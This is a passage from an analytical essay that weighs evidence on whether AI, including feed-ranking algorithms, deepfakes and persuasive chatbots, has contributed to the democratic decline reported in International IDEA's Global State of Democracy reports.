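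In his preface, he wrote that the most extensive declines were in the same areas as in the 2025 edition, including Freedom of Expression, Freedom of the Press and Effective Parliament. The first two concern information, but their indices mostly measure whether people can speak and publish without interference. Information was therefore prominent in both editions' findings as a civil liberties issue, whatever part technology played. The number of consecutive years in which more countries declined than improved rose by two, to 11. It had also risen by two in the 2024 edition.

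Most of the 2026 preface is about the rule of law, the deterioration of American democracy and the link between weak democracies and armed conflict. The press release, *Global Democracy Report* (2026), opens with the same subjects, whereas in 2024 the institute had put AI next to its headline finding on elections. The 2026 release reports record lows in the United States, which the institute blames partly on the concentration of executive power. Casas-Zamora says in the release that "the rapid decline of democracy in the USA" is weakening judicial independence and threatening democracy around the world.

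## Does the evidence show that AI has contributed to democratic decline?

The GSoD Indices can't show whether AI has damaged democracy, because they don't measure AI use. *The Global State of Democracy Indices Codebook* (Tufis and Hudson, 2026) lists ten indicators for Credible Elections. The broadest is a V-Dem question that asks experts to consider the whole process and judge whether the election was free and fair. An expert could give a country a lower score because of many fake videos or because of vote buying, and the score wouldn't show which was the reason.

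The indicators for Freedom of Expression come a little closer to measuring AI's effect. One of the ten is "Limits on content", a section of Freedom House's internet survey worth up to 35 points. According to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net Research Methodology*, four of those points depend on whether governments or other powerful actors manipulate online information, and researchers are to consider automated systems that generate or amplify favoured narratives. Another four depend on how diverse and reliable online information is. International IDEA then sorts the totals into 20 bands of equal size. A country that loses a point because bots dominate its online debates may stay in the same band. If it drops to a lower one, the Indices do not show whether bots or blocked websites were the reason.

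The survey also covers too few countries. The GSoD Indices cover 174, and International IDEA prefers sources with scores for at least 130, but Freedom House assessed only 72 in 2025. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson 2026) reports that Freedom House paused work on 34 of those for the 2026 edition. V-Dem does ask its experts how often governments and parties spread false information on social media, but none of the expression or press indicators uses their answers.

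Even a good measure of disinformation would not separate AI's effect from other causes. Researchers would need to know where campaigns and governments used AI most, and compare those countries with similar ones that used it little. If the Credible Elections score fell by 0.05 in both groups, AI would be an unlikely explanation. The Indices provide the scores for this comparison but not the data on AI use.

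### Is the decline itself overstated?

Some political scientists doubt that democracy has declined as much as expert ratings suggest. Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, tracked democracy using facts that require little judgement, such as how often governments lose elections. They found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade and suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic. They could not rule out that leaders had switched to subtler ways of weakening democracy that only experts would notice.

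The criticism affects the GSoD Indices because they rely heavily on V-Dem. International IDEA (2026) concedes that getting experts to apply the same standards is difficult. V-Dem reduces the problem by having some experts rate several countries, which helps its statistical model detect unusually strict raters. The model helps much less if all the experts become more pessimistic together. If five experts all give an unchanged country a 3 for 2015 and a 2 for 2025, there is no disagreement for the model to correct.

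Knutsen, Marquardt, Seim and colleagues (2024), a group that includes leading members of V-Dem, replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. They found little evidence that experts' standards had shifted, and argued that the factual measures miss much of what backsliding involves. In Poland, for example, the governing party took control of public broadcasting and much of the judiciary after 2015, then lost the 2023 election. That loss would count as a sign of democratic health in a measure based on how often governments are defeated.

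The reply is convincing about the factual measures, though it is hard to rule out a drift shared by all experts. For example, experts who keep reading that AI threatens elections might rate elections more harshly, which would lower the scores whether or not AI had done any harm. This is speculation, but it is another reason not to treat a falling score as evidence about AI. The factual measures would not settle the question either, since voters misled by a fake video can still vote a government out.

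### The timing

If the decline is real, most of it happened too early for generative AI to have caused it. The first year of net decline is 2017, 2016 or 2015, depending on the edition, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Each figure measures change over five years, so some of the decline happened even earlier. The data in the 2023 report end in December 2022, about a month after ChatGPT's release, so the staff who named AI as a threat in the report's introduction could not have based that on its data.

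In 2017, before ChatGPT, people were already using generative AI to make deepfakes, which are fake video or audio of real people. But few had the skill to make convincing ones, and the worldwide decline in democracy had already begun, so deepfakes are not a plausible cause of it.

AI could still have contributed to the decline later. The 2026 edition reports 11 consecutive years of net decline, and ChatGPT was available throughout the last three. The decline may have worsened in that period. The 2024 report found that 47 per cent of countries had declined on at least one factor. In the 2025 report the figure was 54 per cent, or 94 of 173 countries, according to the campaign group Democracy Without Borders. But the two editions use different versions of the Indices, and the second figure compares 2024 with 2019, so it also includes any remaining damage from the pandemic.

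### Ranking algorithms are AI too

One reply to the timing argument is that it relies on too narrow a definition of AI. Social media companies used machine learning to rank posts long before ChatGPT, and Twitter and Instagram moved from chronological to ranked feeds in 2016, close to the start of the net decline. International IDEA's own staff counted ranking as a use of AI in the 2024 report.

The reply removes the objection about timing but does not show that ranking caused the decline. Facebook had ranked its feed for years before 2016, and much else happened around then. Manipulation also has other sources. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025* (2025) reports that the indicator for manipulated online information has declined more consistently than any of the other 20 over the survey's 15 years. That indicator covers pressure on editors and bribes to journalists as well as automated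 accounts.

Experiments on ranking provide better evidence, and their results are mixed. Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023), working with Meta, gave some American users of Facebook and Instagram a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election. These users spent less time on the platforms, but their polarization did not change significantly. Meta had emergency measures against misinformation in place for part of that time, which may have made the ranked feed less harmful than usual.

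Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues (2025) changed the ranking more selectively, and without a platform's cooperation. During the 2024 American campaign, they used a browser extension to move posts expressing hostility to the other party, or support for undemocratic acts, up or down the X feeds of 1,256 users. After ten days, users who saw more of these posts felt colder towards the other party and those who saw fewer felt warmer, in each case by about two points on a 100-point scale.

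This supports part of the mechanism that staff described in Box 9 of the 2021 report, in which platforms increase hostility by promoting confrontation. It also suggests that Meta's chronological feed was a poor test, since a chronological feed can still be full of hostile posts. But both experiments took place in one country and measured attitudes, so neither can show whether ranking weakens courts or parliaments.

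Romania's Constitutional Court has come closer than any other public authority to blaming AI for the failure of a national election. In December 2024 it annulled the first round of the presidential election, won by the far-right outsider Călin Georgescu, partly because of the opaque use of digital technologies and AI in the campaign. Intelligence documents described coordinated accounts promoting him on TikTok, but the court did not estimate how many votes this won him. Annulling the round also discarded millions of valid votes, so the response itself caused part of the harm to the election, much as with the laws against disinformation that staff criticised in 2021.

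### A warning about the future

Another reply is that the reports may be warning about the future rather than explaining the past. This fits the more cautious passages on generative AI in the 2024 report. It also fits *Safeguarding Democracy*, a later International IDEA study of seven countries that voted in 2024, which warned that generative AI could speed up the existing pollution of the information environment.

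A warning can be reasonable before any harm has occurred, so the timing argument does not refute it. This defense does not apply to statements that AI had already done harm, such as those in the 2024 press release and the Associated Press story, because they require evidence of past harm.

### What International IDEA found in later elections

The institute had a good opportunity to look for such harm in 2024, when 1.6 billion people voted in 74 national elections. It reviewed the elections with the Electoral Integrity Project, an academic network that asks experts to rate elections. According to the project's *Electoral Integrity-IDEA report on 'Review of the 2024 Super-Cycle Year of Elections'*, disinformation narratives occurred in at least 80 per cent of the 54 national elections that International IDEA tracked in its Global Election Monitor.

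The review counted 43 of 54 elections, or 79.6 per cent, so "at least" is slightly wrong. More importantly, the figure includes any election in which disinformation was present, so an election with one false story that nobody believed counts the same as one where lies were widespread. Without a comparable figure for earlier years, it also can't show that the problem grew.

*Review of the 2024 Super-Cycle Year of Elections* (Asplund, Bicu and colleagues, 2025) went further and said that the disinformation in these 43 elections "undermined the credibility" of politicians or of the electoral process. A count of incidents can't establish that effect. Researchers would have to compare trust among people who came across the false stories with trust among similar people who did not, or measure trust before and after the stories spread.

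They found that campaigns used AI mainly for satire and that it proved "less disruptive to elections than feared". This judgement covers the year as a whole and does not rule out serious harm in a particular country. The institute had listed the misuse of AI among new risks to elections a year earlier, but this finding gives no support to the idea that generative AI was already a major cause of democratic decline.

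Asplund and colleagues worried more about platforms. They objected to the manipulation of social media algorithms and to attempts by X's owner, Elon Musk, to influence elections abroad. They also criticised Facebook and Instagram for removing fact-checkers, but Meta announced the change in January 2025, and only for the United States, so it cannot have affected the elections under review.

Casas-Zamora did not mention AI in the preface he signed. He named disinformation campaigns first among the challenges facing elections, ahead of extreme weather and the denial of results, and wrote that their cumulative impact "cannot be overstated".

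International IDEA's *Review of the 2025 Year of Elections*, which the two organisations published on 13 October 2026, has chapters on subjects such as the information environment, campaign finance and violence, but none specifically on AI.

### Counts of AI-made content

Other organisations also found less AI-made deception in 2024 than many people had expected. *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, a study by the global civil society alliance CIVICUS, cites a count of 215 cases of deepfake disinformation in the 50 countries that held competitive national elections that year, an average of about four per country. The count comes from the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body.

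The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political uses of AI that the magazine *WIRED* had collected during the 2024 elections and found no intention to deceive in 39 of them. They also argued that people could have made much of the deceptive material cheaply without AI. CIVICUS says that in some countries in the Global South, "cheapfakes", misleading material made with ordinary editing tools, remained more common than deepfakes. It also cites Simon and Altay (2025), who concluded that political elites and mainstream media were more influential sources of disinformation than generative AI.

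These counts include only material that somebody noticed and identified as AI-made, so they may miss a convincing fake in a private WhatsApp group. But a fake that changed an election would probably have reached a very large audience, and journalists were looking hard for one in 2024, so they are unlikely to have missed many cases of that size.

At least one party was regularly using AI in its campaign by the German election of February 2025. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin organisation that monitors online debate, found AI-generated content in about 7 per cent of posts by party accounts of the far-right Alternative für Deutschland on Facebook and Instagram. A party can use AI to illustrate its opinions without deceiving anyone, so the figure measures use rather than harm. The organisation also tested chatbots and found that they gave inaccurate information about elections, with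 more errors in languages other than English. Someone given the wrong polling date could miss their chance to vote, even though nobody meant to mislead them.

All of these findings are already dated, because AI systems have become far more capable since 2024. Vesteinsson describes the rapid adoption of agents that carry out tasks on their own. In 2024 a propagandist usually needed people to run a network of fake accounts, but an agent can now do much of that work. The low counts, though good evidence about 2024, are therefore weak evidence about elections in 2026 or later.

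### Can AI change voters' minds?

The strongest evidence for taking the warning seriously comes from experiments in which people discuss politics with chatbots. Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues (2025) recruited about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and had them talk to a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the typical effect of video advertisements tested in earlier campaigns. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the models moved opposition voters by about ten points.

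Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) studied what makes AI models persuasive by testing 19 of them on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training models for persuasion increased their persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and instructing them how to argue increased it by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, because the models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, some of them false.

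These effects are large for political persuasion. But the participants were paid to take part, whereas a campaign has to find voters willing to argue with its chatbot. If 2 per cent of the electorate did so and each moved by four points, average support would change by 0.08 points, which could matter only in an extremely close race. The effect could be much larger if a company or government biased a chatbot that millions of people already consult.

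Persuading voters is also an ordinary part of democracy. It becomes harmful when it relies on falsehoods or when one side controls the means of persuasion, and the experiments show only that reliance on falsehoods is a real risk. They did not test Casas-Zamora's main concern in 2024, that voters would stop believing honest results. A model instructed to claim that officials had rigged the count might well have that effect, but one instructed to correct such claims might restore trust. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had more than 2,000 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot that presented evidence against it. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.
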